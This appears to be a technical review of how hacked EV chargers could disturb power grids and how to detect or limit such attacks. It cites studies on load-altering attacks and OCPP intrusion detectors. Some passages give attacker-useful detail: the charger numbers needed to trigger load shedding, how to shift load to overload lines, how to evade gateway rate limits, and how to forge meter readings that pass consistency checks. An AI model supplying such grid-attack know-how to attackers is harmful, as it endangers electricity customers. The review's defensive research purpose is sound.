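After the same sudden change in load, a grid with half the energy stored in its spinning machines changes frequency twice as fast. Wind and solar farms connect through electronics and usually add no spinning mass, so a grid is easier to disturb when they supply much of its power. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) reports that the British grid operator aims to keep at least 96 GW·s of stored energy. At that level, a sudden change of 480 MW would reach the traditional British limit of 0.125 Hz per second.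 Many small generators have relays that disconnect them when the frequency changes too fast, which would make a shortage worse. A British programme relaxes the limit to 0.5 Hz per second, and an attacker would need about 1.9 GW to reach that.

Maksud and Lakshminarayana tested larger sudden increases in load on the British grid operator's published 36-zone model, with a total demand of about 40 GW. They added load near London until the frequency crossed each official limit. Without batteries, 660 MW pushed the frequency below 49.8 Hz, the edge of normal operation, and 900 MW pushed it below the statutory limit of 49.5 Hz. At 1,027 MW it reached 48.8 Hz, where relays start to disconnect customers automatically. With 500 MW of fast-reacting batteries, the attack had to reach 1,541 MW to lower the frequency to 48.8 Hz.

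The location of the attack made little difference to how far the frequency fell. When the researchers moved a step of 881 MW between zones, the lowest frequency varied by no more than about 0.01 Hz, although the speed of the fall varied up to fourfold. The model gives all conventional generators the same fixed inertia, so it probably understates the effect of an attack on a windy night, when few of them are running.

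The automatic disconnection at 48.8 Hz, known as load shedding, cuts off some customers to protect supply to the rest. This happened in Britain in August 2019, when a lightning strike and failures at a wind farm and a gas power station removed almost 1,900 MW of generation. Relays cut off about a million customers, and supply returned within an hour. An attack of this size would be serious but far from a national blackout.

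### From megawatts to chargers

The table converts these amounts into chargers at two common power levels.

| Change in load | Comparison | Chargers at 150 kW | Chargers at 11 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | Roughly Germany's share of the containment reserve | 4,000 | 55,000 |
| 1,027 MW | Load shedding in the British model, no batteries | 6,850 | 93,000 |
| 1,541 MW | Load shedding in the British model, 500 MW of batteries | 10,300 | 140,000 |
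| 3,000 MW | Containment reserve of continental Europe | 20,000 | 273,000 |

These numbers count only chargers whose load can change by their full power at the moment the attacker chooses. To cause a sudden drop in load, the attacker needs a car charging at each one. The IEA estimates that public charging points in Europe are in use 10% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would need to control about 40,000 fast chargers to have 4,000 in use. Many of those cars would be drawing less than full power because their batteries were nearly full.

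To raise load suddenly, an attacker needs chargers with cars that are plugged in but not charging. Few cars are in this state at motorway sites, but many are at home, where owners plug in during the evening and charging waits for a cheaper night tariff. An attacker could therefore add load more easily through home chargers and remove it more easily through busy public sites. Two-way charging makes both easier, since a car that switches from charging at 11 kW to discharging at 11 kW changes the balance by 22 kW.

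One stolen administrator's account can be enough to compromise a whole network of chargers, so an attacker may not need to break into each one separately. An attacker who had to visit each charger could not realistically reach 600 MW.

### Switching in time with the grid

Groups of generators in distant parts of a large grid can swing against each other, typically once every few seconds. These oscillations normally die out. An attacker who switches load on and off in the same rhythm adds energy with each swing, so even a modest load can build up an oscillation large enough to make relays disconnect lines or generators. *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) describes such "dynamic" attacks as more severe than a single sudden change in load.

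Fast chargers are attractive for attacking the grid because their power can change quickly. *DCeption* (2026), a paper on wireless interference with the communication in fast-charging cables, mentions that someone in control of many powerful chargers might attack a grid by ramping them up and down at the right times. Its experiments tested slow charging and overcharging of individual vehicles, not such an attack.

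The attacker's main difficulty is timing. If the grid swings once every four seconds, a command that arrives two seconds late helps to stop the oscillation. Commands from a management system often travel over mobile networks with varying delays, and charger models differ in how quickly they respond. Malicious firmware with an accurate clock could avoid the network delay, but the attacker would first have to install it on thousands of chargers.

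This attack should also be easier to recognise than a single step change in load, because neither drivers nor tariffs make load rise and fall every four seconds. The exception is a charger that adjusts its load to follow the grid frequency as a paid service.

### Results from very small grids

Two earlier studies suggest that an attacker would need far fewer chargers than the table implies. *Electric Vehicle Attack Impact on Power Grid Operation* (Sayed, Atallah and colleagues, 2021) used two textbook grids, one with nine nodes and one with seven. On the nine-node grid, 3,000 cars that all started charging at 7.2 kW each added 21.6 MW of demand. The frequency fell, and the researchers warned that generators would disconnect, possibly causing a blackout.

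In another simulation, a switching attack alternated every ten seconds between charging 2,900 cars at one node and discharging 8,300 at another. In a third test, on the seven-node grid, 50 MW of extra charging at one node overloaded a line. When that line tripped, the others failed one after another.

The study found that 30 MW of vehicle charging can destabilise the nine-node grid, which recovers from 48 MW of household load. But the grid's total load is only about 315 MW, so 30 MW is nearly a tenth of it. The same share of a 75 GW load, about what Germany uses at a busy time, would be about 7 GW. That is close to the combined capacity of all public chargers in Germany, and Germany also shares its frequency with most of continental Europe.

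Sayed and colleagues also assumed that the chargers have a power factor of 0.6, which increases the effect. At that power factor, a 30 MW load also draws 40 megavolt-amperes of reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work and, in large amounts, pulls the voltage down. The assumption is pessimistic because modern chargers normally correct their power factor to nearly 1, but the researchers point out that an attacker might reprogram some chargers to draw more reactive power.

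The other study, *MaDEVIoT* (Acharya, Khan and colleagues, 2023), simulated what would happen if all the chargers in Manhattan stopped at once. With the chargers of 2022, the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.04 Hz, which is harmless. With the number the city planned for 2030, about 250 MW of charging, it rose to 62.1 Hz. Generator relays in North America can trip at 61.2 Hz, so the researchers concluded that all the generators would disconnect. An earlier paper, *Public Plug-in Electric Vehicles + Grid Data* (2019), had shown how an attacker could plan an attack in Manhattan using public data on chargers and the grid.

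Tesla accounted for most of the projected load. An attacker would need 148 MW of active charging, or 63% of the load at Tesla's chargers, to raise the grid's frequency to 61.2 Hz. An attack on all the other companies' chargers together raised it only to 60.1 Hz.

The Manhattan model has 12 nodes and no connection to any other grid, but Manhattan is part of the Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of eastern North America. For an isolated grid that stores 10 GW·s of kinetic energy, a plausible amount for a 2 GW island, the frequency formula gives an initial rise of 0.44 Hz per second after a loss of 148 MW of load. On a grid with 200 GW·s, the rate would be 0.02 Hz per second, and the Eastern Interconnection stores far more than that.

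The predicted blackout could therefore happen only if Manhattan had already lost its outside connections, for example after a storm. The model also keeps the grid fixed while charging grows, so by 2050 the projected chargers overload three of six lines without any attack. A utility would presumably reinforce those lines before then. Where one company runs most of the chargers, one break-in can reach most of the charging load. This finding about market share is more robust because it does not depend on the grid model.

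### The dispute over blackouts

The argument over whether such attacks could black out a large grid began with *BlackIoT*, a 2018 paper about hijacked household appliances such as air conditioners and water heaters. Its simulations produced local outages and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. In one simulation, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator in a model of the western US grid. In another, a 1% rise in demand caused 263 line failures in a model of the Polish grid and cut off 86% of the load.

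Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, argued that these results left out much of the equipment that protects a real grid. The earlier frequency simulation used a grid of at most nine nodes, the same textbook model that Sayed and colleagues later used. It also had no load shedding, which in a real grid normally starts before the frequency is low enough for generators to disconnect.

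The Polish result depended on how lines were assumed to fail. Huang and colleagues criticised models that remove a line as soon as it is overloaded by any amount. Real relays trip after a delay, which is longer for smaller overloads. During that delay, the flows may change again or operators may correct them.

They repeated the attacks on a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes, which included load shedding and relay timing. None caused a blackout. They then designed stronger attacks, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered demand to weaken the grid before a final step. The strongest, with more than 8 million hijacked air conditioners, split the grid into separate islands and triggered load shedding, but most of the system kept running. At 1 kW each, 8 million air conditioners draw 8 GW, equivalent to more than 50,000 fast chargers at full power.

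These results are strong evidence against predictions of a total blackout, because the simulation models a real grid and includes the protection that operators rely on. An attack could still cause harm, since load shedding leaves people without electricity and the separate islands would be more vulnerable to the next fault. The results also depend on relays working as intended, and wrongly set relays have helped to spread blackouts in the past.

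One of the three sceptics later helped write a reply, *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022), which considers an attacker who knows the state of the grid. This attacker uses a measure of instability to strike when and where the grid is weakest, rather than switching devices everywhere at random. This weakens the sceptical case, since a grid that survives one attack may not survive a smaller one under worse conditions. But the attacker needs detailed, current knowledge of the grid as well as control of many devices.

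An attacker could also wait for a natural or technical disturbance. Acharya and colleagues cite research in which attacks that coincided with one needed less charging load to destabilise the grid. The containment reserve can cover one large loss, but part of it may still be in use if a second loss follows a few minutes later. In many countries, a power station failure becomes public within minutes, so this strategy requires less inside information than the one in *MaDIoT 2.0*.

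The sceptics have the stronger evidence on large interconnected grids, where a blackout would require an enormous load or unusually good timing. Load shedding and local outages are more plausible, especially on islands and smaller grids. Route Fifty (2019) reported that an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory thought such attacks were unlikely but could become more likely. The available load has grown since then. Acharya and colleagues put the number of public charging points worldwide at 1.3 million in 2020, less than a fifth of the total at the end of 2025.

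### Overloading lines without moving the frequency

Reserves and load shedding respond to frequency, so they offer little protection against an attack that leaves the total load unchanged. Suppose a single line between two regions can carry 1,000 MW and is carrying 950 MW from north to south. An attacker reduces charging by 100 MW in the north and increases it by 100 MW in the south. Total load and frequency stay the same, but the line now has to carry 1,050 MW, which is 50 MW over its limit.

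In *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure*, Kuroptev, Steinke and Karangelos (2026) studied this attack on a reconstructed model of the German transmission grid with 585 nodes and 948 lines and transformers. They took each public charger's location, power and operator from the official register and assigned each charger to a nearby grid node. The chargers had a combined capacity of 6.6 GW. The 20 largest of the 11,201 operators held 58% of it, an average of about 190 MW each.

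The researchers let a simulated attacker take over two or ten of these 20 operators and choose the changes in load that would overload the most lines and transformers. They limited the net change to 600 MW in either direction, close to Germany's share of the containment reserve, so that the frequency would stay under control. The attacker could shift more than 600 MW between places, because the limit applied only to the net change.

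| Situation | Load | Wind | Solar | Overloads, two operators hacked | Overloads, ten operators hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium load, high renewables | 62 GW | 33 GW | 25 GW | 4 | 10 |
| High load, low renewables | 75 GW | 2 GW | 0 GW | 4 | 12 |
| Low load, no solar | 42 GW | 33 GW | 0 GW | 4 | 8 |
| Low load, low wind | 42 GW | 2 GW | 25 GW | 2 | 6 |

Hacking two operators was enough to cause at least two overloads in every situation, more than the single failure the N-1 rule covers. In the high-load case with ten hacked operators, the overloads were around Munich and in the Rhine-Ruhr and Rhine-Main areas, where the lines were already heavily loaded. The attacker cut load sharply at a few nodes and raised it at others nearby.

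The study's assumptions favour the attacker, who knows the whole state of the grid and always finds the best attack. The researchers also assumed that 70% of charging capacity is in use at once, that every charging car can feed power back into the grid, and that the attacker can start charging at every idle charger. For an operator with installed capacity L, the limits on the attack are

largest cut = L × C × (1 + V)

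largest rise = L × (1 − C) × A

where C is the share of capacity in use, V is the share of that charging that can reverse, and A is the share of idle capacity that the attacker can start. With the study's values of C = 0.7, V = 1 and A = 1, an operator with 100 MW of chargers gives the attacker a cut of 140 MW or a rise of 30 MW. If only 10% of the capacity is in use and no car can discharge, the largest cut is 10 MW, or one fourteenth as much. Kuroptev and colleagues acknowledge that they chose high values, which they see as representing a busier network and a more modern fleet in the near future.

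An overload in this study is also much less severe than a blackout. The researchers counted a line as overloaded when its flow was 5% above its permanent rating, and they did not simulate what would happen next. Relays would not trip for some time at such a small overload, by the reasoning of Huang and colleagues. Operators could use that time to change the output of power stations, and *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* develops ways to check in advance whether this would clear the overloads quickly enough. Operators can also run the grid with more spare capacity beforehand. Route Fifty described a test on a 39-node model in which protecting against a 9% jump in demand raised operating costs by about 6%.

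The study is therefore good evidence that hacked chargers could push the German grid outside its normal safety margin, if charging becomes as intensive as the researchers assume. The trend is in that direction. Germany's public charging capacity had reached about 8.3 GW by April 2026, according to Kuroptev's conference report for emergenCITY, *Journey to PSCC 2026 in Limassol*. The study leaves out home chargers, which would give an attacker more load to shift.

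### Splitting control systems into segments

Kuroptev and colleagues propose that each large operator divide its control system into separate segments, so that an intruder in one cannot reach chargers in another. They tested a limit of 50 MW per segment, equal to about 330 chargers at 150 kW, which would give the 20 large operators a total of 86 segments. In the high-load situation, an attacker who took over any ten segments could overload at most one line or transformer. With a limit of 100 MW, two overloads remained possible.

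The researchers compared this rule with a more targeted method, which repeatedly finds the worst attack and splits the segments it uses. The targeted method needed 70 segments for the same protection, and the simple rule needed 23% more. The true minimum could be lower than 70, but the exact calculation was too slow for most of the German cases. On a 24-node test grid, where the exact calculation finished, the minimum was 6 segments, while a simple capacity limit needed 10.

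Giving each region its own segment worked badly. One regional scheme reached 113 segments and still allowed more than one overload. The worst attacks move load between neighbouring nodes, and an attacker who compromises a regional segment controls the chargers at both. The 50 MW rule instead spreads the chargers at each node evenly across an operator's segments.

The protection depends on how independent the segments are. The researchers mention separating them with private networks, separate staff and independently developed hardware and software, at very different costs. If all the segments run the same software, one flaw could let an attacker into all of them, which is a realistic concern given the 11 platforms with the same four flaws. Cheaper separation would still help against a stolen password, as long as no account can control more than one segment.

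Unlike detection, segmentation limits the damage even when nobody notices the attack. It could also limit the harm from a false alarm if an automated response disconnects only one segment at a time.

### Redirecting drivers to the same chargers

An attacker may be able to overload local lines without breaking into any charger, by manipulating drivers' charging navigation to send them to the same stations. *Remedying Cross-Domain EV Cyber Risk* (gHale, 2026), an article on the industrial security site ISSSource, reported on this attack. The underlying research is in Ma and Bu's *Design of Joint Cyber-Attacks on Electric Vehicle Charging*, a 2026 journal paper.

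Charging navigation recommends a station by weighing the price against the driving time. In the simulated attack, false traffic data makes the roads to other stations look congested, and a false price makes the target station look slightly cheaper than the rest. The target then ranks best for drivers who care about time and for those who care about money. The navigation directed one simulated driver to a station ten minutes away instead of the usual one five minutes away.

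Ma and Bu tested the attack on a model of 46 road junctions and a local distribution grid with 33 nodes. They targeted three stations, each with twenty 150 kW chargers. When the stations filled up at a time of high demand, six lines carried more than 1.5 times their rated load, and the voltage fell below the safe range at 11 nodes.

The size of the stations explains much of this result. Together they can draw 9 MW, while the standard version of the 33-node grid has a total load of about 3.7 MW. A utility would normally reinforce the lines or limit the stations' combined power before connecting them, because the stations could also fill up on a busy holiday. The attack is also slow because cars have to drive to the stations and queue. It could cause a local outage but would have little effect on the frequency of a large grid.

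ISSSource presents the attack as an alternative to breaking into the grid's protected communication network. Under the paper's assumptions, however, the attacker must first get into the utility's monitoring network and collect some of its measurements to choose the best targets. A less careful attacker could skip this step and pick large stations from a public map, but would be less certain of overloading anything.

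A detector at the charger would be unlikely to catch this attack, because the drivers are real customers and their charging sessions are valid. Ma and Bu suggest monitoring prices and navigation recommendations instead. In their model, charging prices normally follow local electricity prices, so a station whose price departs from that pattern is suspicious. So is a station that navigation keeps recommending as the quickest choice to drivers in many different parts of a city.

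## Detectors that read network traffic and charging messages

A network-based detector can measure packets or read the charging messages inside them. Measuring packets is easier, but commands that could disturb the grid often look normal unless the detector reads the messages.

### From packets to alerts

Dalamagkas, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues (2025), in *Federated detection of open charge point protocol 1.6 cyberattacks*, built a detector that follows the usual steps:

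1. Capture: the site's network switch copies the chargers' traffic to a spare port, where a program records it. The detector receives only a copy, so it cannot delay or block a message.
2. Grouping: software sorts the packets into flows. A flow is a series of packets between the same two network addresses and ports. With a timeout of 120 seconds, a connection that stays open all day becomes many short flows.
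3. Features: software turns each flow into a row of numbers, such as its duration, the packet count in each direction and the average gap between packets.
4. Classification: a trained model labels the row as normal or as one of four attacks.
5. Alert: the detector reports any attack to the operator's security monitoring system.

This capture method works where chargers share a network switch, as in a car park. Chargers with their own mobile connections need a detector elsewhere.

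Grouping packets into flows can leave very few examples of normal behaviour. In the recordings used in *FALCON-C* (Bean and Manias, 2026), about 74,000 packets of normal traffic became only 82 flows. The full set had 547,854 flows, nearly all of them from attacks.

Bean and Manias trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each flow's features into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the originals from them. Because it was trained only on normal traffic, it should rebuild familiar flows well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error raises an alarm. Their first threshold wrongly flagged seven of the 65 normal flows used for training. They then also treated a narrow band of higher errors as normal, which cleared five of the seven. A threshold fitted so closely to a few flows from one charger may not work on another.

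### How a boosted-tree classifier decides

Flow data is a table with one row per flow, and boosted decision trees are a popular way to classify such tables. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the features and ends with a score. In boosting, the software trains the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds up the scores from all the trees and converts the total, s, into a probability of attack:

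probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a model with three decision trees receives two busy network flows. One comes from a fake charger that floods the management system with heartbeat messages, and the other comes from a real charger uploading a diagnostic log.

| Question | Heartbeat flood | Log upload |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 packets? | Yes: +1.5 | Yes: +1.5 |
| Average gap below one second? | Yes: +1.0 | Yes: +1.0 |
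| Average packet larger than 800 bytes? | No: +0.4 | Yes: −3.0 |
| Total score | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| Probability of attack | 95% | 38% |

With only the first two trees, the model would flag both flows. The third tree corrects the mistake on the log upload. If the alarm threshold is 50%, only the flood raises an alarm. Real models often have hundreds of trees, with several questions in each.

Decision trees suit flow data because each split compares one feature with one threshold, so it does not matter that one column is in seconds and another in bytes. They can also combine features, leave out unhelpful ones and classify traffic quickly on modest hardware.

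But a tree can also learn a misleading shortcut. Bean and Manias found that a few source addresses were strongly associated with normal traffic in their dataset. A model that learned those addresses could score very well in testing and fail at any other site.

Boosting also cannot separate attacks that look alike in the available features. *VAE-XGBoost* (Asim et al., 2026) tested XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, on records of device activity instead of network flows. XGBoost caught 98% of backdoors but correctly identified only 21% of one type of stealthy port scan.

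### What encryption hides

Flow features show floods and scans clearly. A flood produces unusually many packets or connections, while a scan makes short connections to many ports. Both remain visible when the traffic is encrypted, because encryption hides the content of messages but not their number, approximate size or timing.

A malicious charging command can be a single message of normal size. Raising a current limit from 15 to 32 amperes, for example, leaves the message the same length because both numbers have two digits. TLS prevents someone on the network from altering the limit in transit, but it also encrypts commands sent from a stolen administrator account. A detector outside the encrypted connection cannot read those commands, and their traffic looks ordinary.

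*Detecting Anomalies in Encrypted EV Charging Control Protocol*, a workshop paper, applies an anomaly detector to encrypted traffic between vehicles and chargers. The method relies on this traffic being so regular that a new pattern may indicate misuse. It is less likely to detect a harmful command that follows the usual pattern.

To read the commands, a detector needs access to the messages after decryption.

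| Position of the detector | Access to OCPP messages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch or router at the site | Only if they are unencrypted or it has the keys | Usually limited to flow features |
| Gateway that decrypts and re-encrypts traffic | All messages that pass through it | An intruder in the gateway can send commands too |
| Management system, after decryption | Messages from all chargers | An intruder there may be able to turn the detector off |
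| Software inside the charger | Messages of that charger | It cannot see a coordinated attack, and malicious firmware can disable it |

A detector on the site's switch may not be able to decrypt the traffic even with a copy of the management system's private key. Boussaha, Fresno Gómez and colleagues note in *CheckOCPP* that OCPP recommends key exchange with forward secrecy, which gives each connection its own temporary keys that nobody can work out later from the private key. The detector would need to get those temporary keys from the charger or the management system.

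Bean and Manias recommend placing the detector at the management system, where Joglekar and colleagues placed their network-based detector. The operator can run the detector on a separate server with its own administrator accounts to keep an intruder from disabling it. The detector's records also need protection, because decrypted messages can contain the identifiers drivers use to pay.

### Reading fields, sequences and timing

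A protocol-aware detector interprets the messages themselves. This is practical for OCPP because the protocol has few message actions. Version 1.6 has 28 and version 2.0.1 has about 63, according to *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026). The detector also has to store earlier requests, because an OCPP response identifies the request it answers by its ID number, not by the name of the action.

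Dalamagkas and colleagues built OCPPFlowMeter to extract this information. It describes each flow with 54 features, 20 of which come from the OCPP messages. The OCPP features include the number of heartbeats, the highest current limit in a charging profile and the largest jump between energy readings. The researchers tested it against four attacks, using two real ABB chargers and a group of simulated ones.

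| Attack | What the attacker does | Most useful clue |
|---|---|---|
| Charging profile manipulation | Raises the current limit in commands to chargers | Unusually high limit |
| Denial of charge | Replaces the driver's identifier with a random value | Rejected authorisation after a remote start |
| Heartbeat flood | Sends heartbeats from many fake chargers, every second or faster | Too many heartbeats |
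| Unauthorised access | Tries to connect many fake chargers that the system rejects | Many failed connections |

A neural network trained on ordinary flow features was 99.52% accurate, compared with 99.66% for one trained on the OCPPFlowMeter features. This result does not fit the researchers' claim that ordinary flow features cannot reveal the profile manipulation or the denial of charge. The test had equal numbers of normal flows and of each attack, so a model that could not tell those two attacks from normal traffic would be at most about 60% accurate.

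The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The model may have recognised the interception itself. To change the messages, the attacker rerouted them through another computer, which probably altered the gaps between packets. A harmful command from a hijacked management system would not alter the gaps this way. The results are therefore weak evidence that the detector can recognise harmful commands by their content.

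Both attacks also depended on unencrypted OCPP. TLS would have stopped them, but it would also have prevented the detector at the switch from reading the messages.

The network trained on OCPPFlowMeter features wrongly flagged 0.08% of normal flows. But a charger that is active all day can produce 720 two-minute flows, so 1,000 such chargers could cause nearly 600 false alarms a day at that false-alarm rate.

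OCPPFlowMeter also loses the order of events, because it counts the messages in each flow. *A Novel OCPP-Centric Hybrid Testbed and Dataset for EV Charging Infrastructure Security* (Odimegwu, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), from Coventry University and partners, describes a testbed that keeps more of this information. It combines real chargers, test equipment and simulated vehicles. Its dataset has more than 55 features, covering message fields, changes of state, timing, the complexity of message content and network traffic. The dataset can be used to build detectors, but it does not show how well they work.

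States are useful because a charging session has to follow a certain order. *EVECTOR* divides a session into the states unmated, mated, initialise, check and charge. A jump from unmated to charge is invalid because no cable is connected. A jump from charge to unmated also breaks the expected order, but it can happen when the connection is suddenly lost. A detector that accepts only the expected order would raise a false alarm in that case.

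The detector can check timing in a similar way. The management system sends each charger a set interval for its heartbeats, so the detector can compare the actual interval with the set one.

### A valid sequence in the wrong context

The denial-of-charge attack shows why context matters. A driver taps "start" in an app, and these messages follow:

1. The management system sends the charger a remote start command with the driver's identifier.
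2. The charger asks the management system to authorise the identifier it received.
3. The management system answers that the identifier is invalid.

Every message has the correct format, and the messages come in a permitted order. Rejections are also common, for example when a driver uses an expired card. But the management system supplied this identifier itself moments earlier and should already have checked it, so someone may have changed it on the way to the charger.

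A detector that only counts rejections would not detect anything unusual, so it has to connect the rejection to the remote start command just before it. At the management system, the detector can compare the identifier in the command with the one that came back. If they match, a software fault or a newly blocked account is a more likely cause.

Sometimes the context needed to judge a command is what other chargers are doing. A routine command to stop charging could disturb the grid if it goes to hundreds of chargers within a second. Such a mass command may also be a mistake. *Motivation and Design of the OCPP Security Service* (Carroll, Edwards and Chang, 2024), a report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, cites a scenario in which an inattentive employee stops charging at several stations. The sudden loss of load raises the voltage, which could trip protective equipment and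 cut power to nearby customers.

An unusual change to a charging request can also be innocent. *Benchmarking Cyberattack Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure with User Updates* (Chen, Jacob and Zhang, 2026) reports a real session in which the driver cut the requested energy from 68 to 34 kWh. An attacker with access to an authorised app or charger could send the same kind of request.

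### Malicious messages from a vehicle

The link between vehicle and charger needs separate monitoring because a detector at the management system does not receive ISO 15118 messages. In *Injection Attacks and Detection Strategy in Front-End Vehicle-to-Grid Communication*, Poudel, Baugh and colleagues studied an attacker who puts an extra communication module in their own car. When the car looks for the charger on the network, the module answers in the charger's place. It then connects to the real charger and relays messages between the car and the charger, inserting malicious content.

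The researchers tested this on a software emulator by inserting commands to delete files or load code from the internet, as well as malware of up to 20 KB. The tests showed that such content could reach the charger. It could do damage only if a flaw in the charger's software caused the charger to run the content instead of treating it as text. TLS does not prevent the attack, because the attacker controls one end of the connection.

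Poudel and colleagues then collected 3,000 traffic samples, half of them malicious, and used 20% for testing. They removed network addresses and port numbers, which avoids one of the shortcuts described earlier. The models used only three features: round-trip time, the length of the message content and the packet rate.

| Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, which separates the classes with a boundary | 91.6% | 13.7% |
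| Feedforward neural network | 93.3% | 10.1% |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 94.5% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional neural network, which looks for local patterns | 95.1% | 7.2% |

These figures are approximate. The paper's printed formula for the detection rate differs from the usual formula for recall, and some of its accuracy figures are inconsistent with its other figures. Accuracy must lie between recall and the share of normal samples that the model correctly identifies as normal. For the support vector machine, these would be 91.6% and 86.3%, but the paper gives an accuracy of 92.3%.

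Even the best false-positive rate is too high for blocking vehicles automatically. With one decision per charging session, the detector would wrongly flag about one in 14 honest drivers. The three features also capture little of a message's content. The models may have learned that relayed messages arrive later and that malware makes messages longer. If so, a short malicious command sent directly by the car's own software would be harder to catch.

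A fixed check could stop one of the demonstrated attacks more reliably than a machine-learning detector. In that attack, researchers hid a malicious instruction in the field that names the communication protocol. Only a few protocol names are valid, so the charger can reject anything else, but it must do so before passing the message to logging software that might run the instruction.

### Learned detectors and fixed rules

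Operators can write similar checks for OCPP. A fixed rule might reject any current limit above the site's safe maximum. An allow-list is stricter and blocks every message it does not include.

Carroll and colleagues designed a gateway that works this way. It sits between the chargers and the management system and checks each message before passing it on. For example, a charger may not send a firmware update command, and every response must match an earlier request. If someone connects using the identifier of a charger that is already online, the gateway closes the new connection. This would block the takeover method in CISA's 2026 advisories as long as the real charger stays connected.

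The gateway also limits how often commands can start or stop charging, for example to two every ten seconds. At that rate, an attacker would need more than five and a half hours to switch 4,000 fast chargers through one gateway. If the operator had 100 gateways with 40 chargers each, the attack would still take over three minutes. Grid operators can handle a load change spread over minutes much more easily than a sudden one.

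With such a limit, if 40 drivers try to start charging at once, the last one has to wait about three minutes. The gateway also tells the management system that a command succeeded before the charger has received it, so staff may think a car has stopped charging when it hasn't. The 2024 design did not yet check charging profiles, so an attacker could avoid the limit by setting the current to 0 amperes instead of sending a stop command.

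Checking the format of messages offers much less protection. CheckOCPP compares each message with the official OCPP format. It found that a real charger answered a request containing a setting name over the 50-character limit, when it should have rejected the request. This helps find faulty software, but a correctly formatted command to stop every charger would pass the check.

Few studies test rule-based and learned detectors on the same attacks. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025), a survey of detectors for networks inside cars, lists some rule-based systems that produced no false positives or detected every anomaly. The precision of one learned detector ranged from 32.3% to 100%. These systems faced different attacks on different equipment, so the numbers do not show which approach is better.

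Bean and Manias describe a neural network by Kabir and colleagues (2021) designed to detect coordinated switching attacks in OCPP requests. It missed about 30% of attacks after 20 seconds of switching and 10% after 30 seconds. A sudden change in load could disturb the grid's frequency well before then. A limit on commands acts from the start of an attack, so on this rough comparison it is the better first defence.

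Learned detectors are more useful where normal behaviour is too varied for simple rules. A current of 32 amperes may be routine at noon and suspicious at night on a site with a weak grid connection. Writing and updating a rule for every such combination would take a lot of work. An anomaly detector may also detect an attack that nobody thought to write a rule for.

This flexibility leads to false alarms. A detector by Terruggia and colleagues (2025), which Bean and Manias also cover, caught 98.6% of floods, but only 52% of its alarms were correct. Many of the false alarms came close in time to real attacks, so they would waste less of the staff's time than alarms scattered across the day. Terruggia (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity and EV Charging* that adding synthetic data improved detection on a testbed with chargers from several manufacturers.

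For now, the evidence favours fixed limits on any command that can change power at many chargers, with learned detectors alerting staff to suspicious behaviour within those limits. The public *Federated OCPP 1.6 Intrusion Detection Dataset* includes the raw recordings of the four OCPPFlowMeter attacks, each of which has a clue that an engineer could turn into a rule. Researchers could run these rules and a learned detector on the same recordings and compare how many errors each makes.

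## Detectors that watch the device, its power draw and charging requests

Network traffic gives little evidence of a program hidden inside a charger, or of a charger that draws more power than it reports. To find these, a detector needs data from the charger's processor, from electricity meters or from drivers' charging requests.

| Data | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Processor counters and system calls | Hidden programs and backdoors | Harmful commands that the charger's normal software carries out |
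| Measured and reported power | Forged readings, or more load than the charger reports | Forged readings that all agree with each other |
| Charging requests | Unusual changes to the requested energy or departure time | Small changes spread over many cars |

Processor counters record events such as cache misses, when the processor has to wait for data that isn't in its fast memory. System calls are requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. Cryptojacking, the secret use of someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency, keeps the processor busy, which changes the counters and raises the power use of the charger's computer. A backdoor, which gives an intruder a hidden way back in, may need little processing power but still makes system calls to receive commands.

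Commands from a stolen administrator account leave few such traces, because the charger's own software carries them out as usual.

### Checking power readings against physics

A fast charger supplies direct current, so its power reading should equal voltage times current. If it reports 400 V, 125 A and 40 kW instead of 50 kW, at least one of the readings is wrong. For alternating current, the calculation also requires the power factor, and for a three-phase charger it requires the sum of all three phases. The check needs some tolerance because sensors have small errors and may not take their readings at the same moment.

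An attacker who knows the formula can pass the check by changing the current along with the power. A report of 400 V, 100 A and 40 kW is consistent even if the car is drawing 50 kW. Old readings from the same charger also pass, because they were correct when the charger recorded them.

Comparing the charger's readings with those from a separate meter is a stronger check. Suppose ten chargers at a site each report 11 kW and the building's other loads use 20 kW. The site's main meter should show about 130 kW. If it shows 185 kW, five of the chargers may be drawing 22 kW each.

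The comparison does not show which reading is wrong. A falsified main meter reading could make correctly working chargers look suspect, and an attacker who controls both the meter and the chargers can make their readings agree. The main meter should therefore have its own credentials and, if possible, its own network connection. The utility can repeat the comparison at the transformer that supplies the site, which the attacker is less likely to control. Small forgeries may still go undetected. If the operator tolerates a 2% difference at a site drawing 1 MW, a 15 kW error will not raise an alarm.

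Kern (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Cyber Attack Prevention and Detection for Electric Vehicle Charging* that a compromised charger can send arbitrary meter readings unless the meter itself authenticates them. A meter can do this by digitally signing each reading. The signature proves which meter produced the reading and that nobody altered it afterwards, but a meter with a manipulated sensor will sign false readings.

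Without such signatures, the readings may not come from the charger. Sayed and Sarieddine tested 16 live management systems and found that a fake charger could connect to each one using a real charger's identifier. A program on the attacker's computer can easily generate readings that satisfy P = V × I.

Kern also describes a combined attack, in which hacked chargers raise demand while reporting normal readings. A detector that relies only on the chargers' reports would miss it, but an independent meter would measure the extra load.

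### The hybrid detector's host results

The 2026 hybrid detector by Joglekar and colleagues has one part at the management system and another at a charger, and it raises an alarm if either part does. The part at the charger uses two models, one for host events (processor counters and system activity) and one for power. The detector was 99.99% accurate on network traffic.

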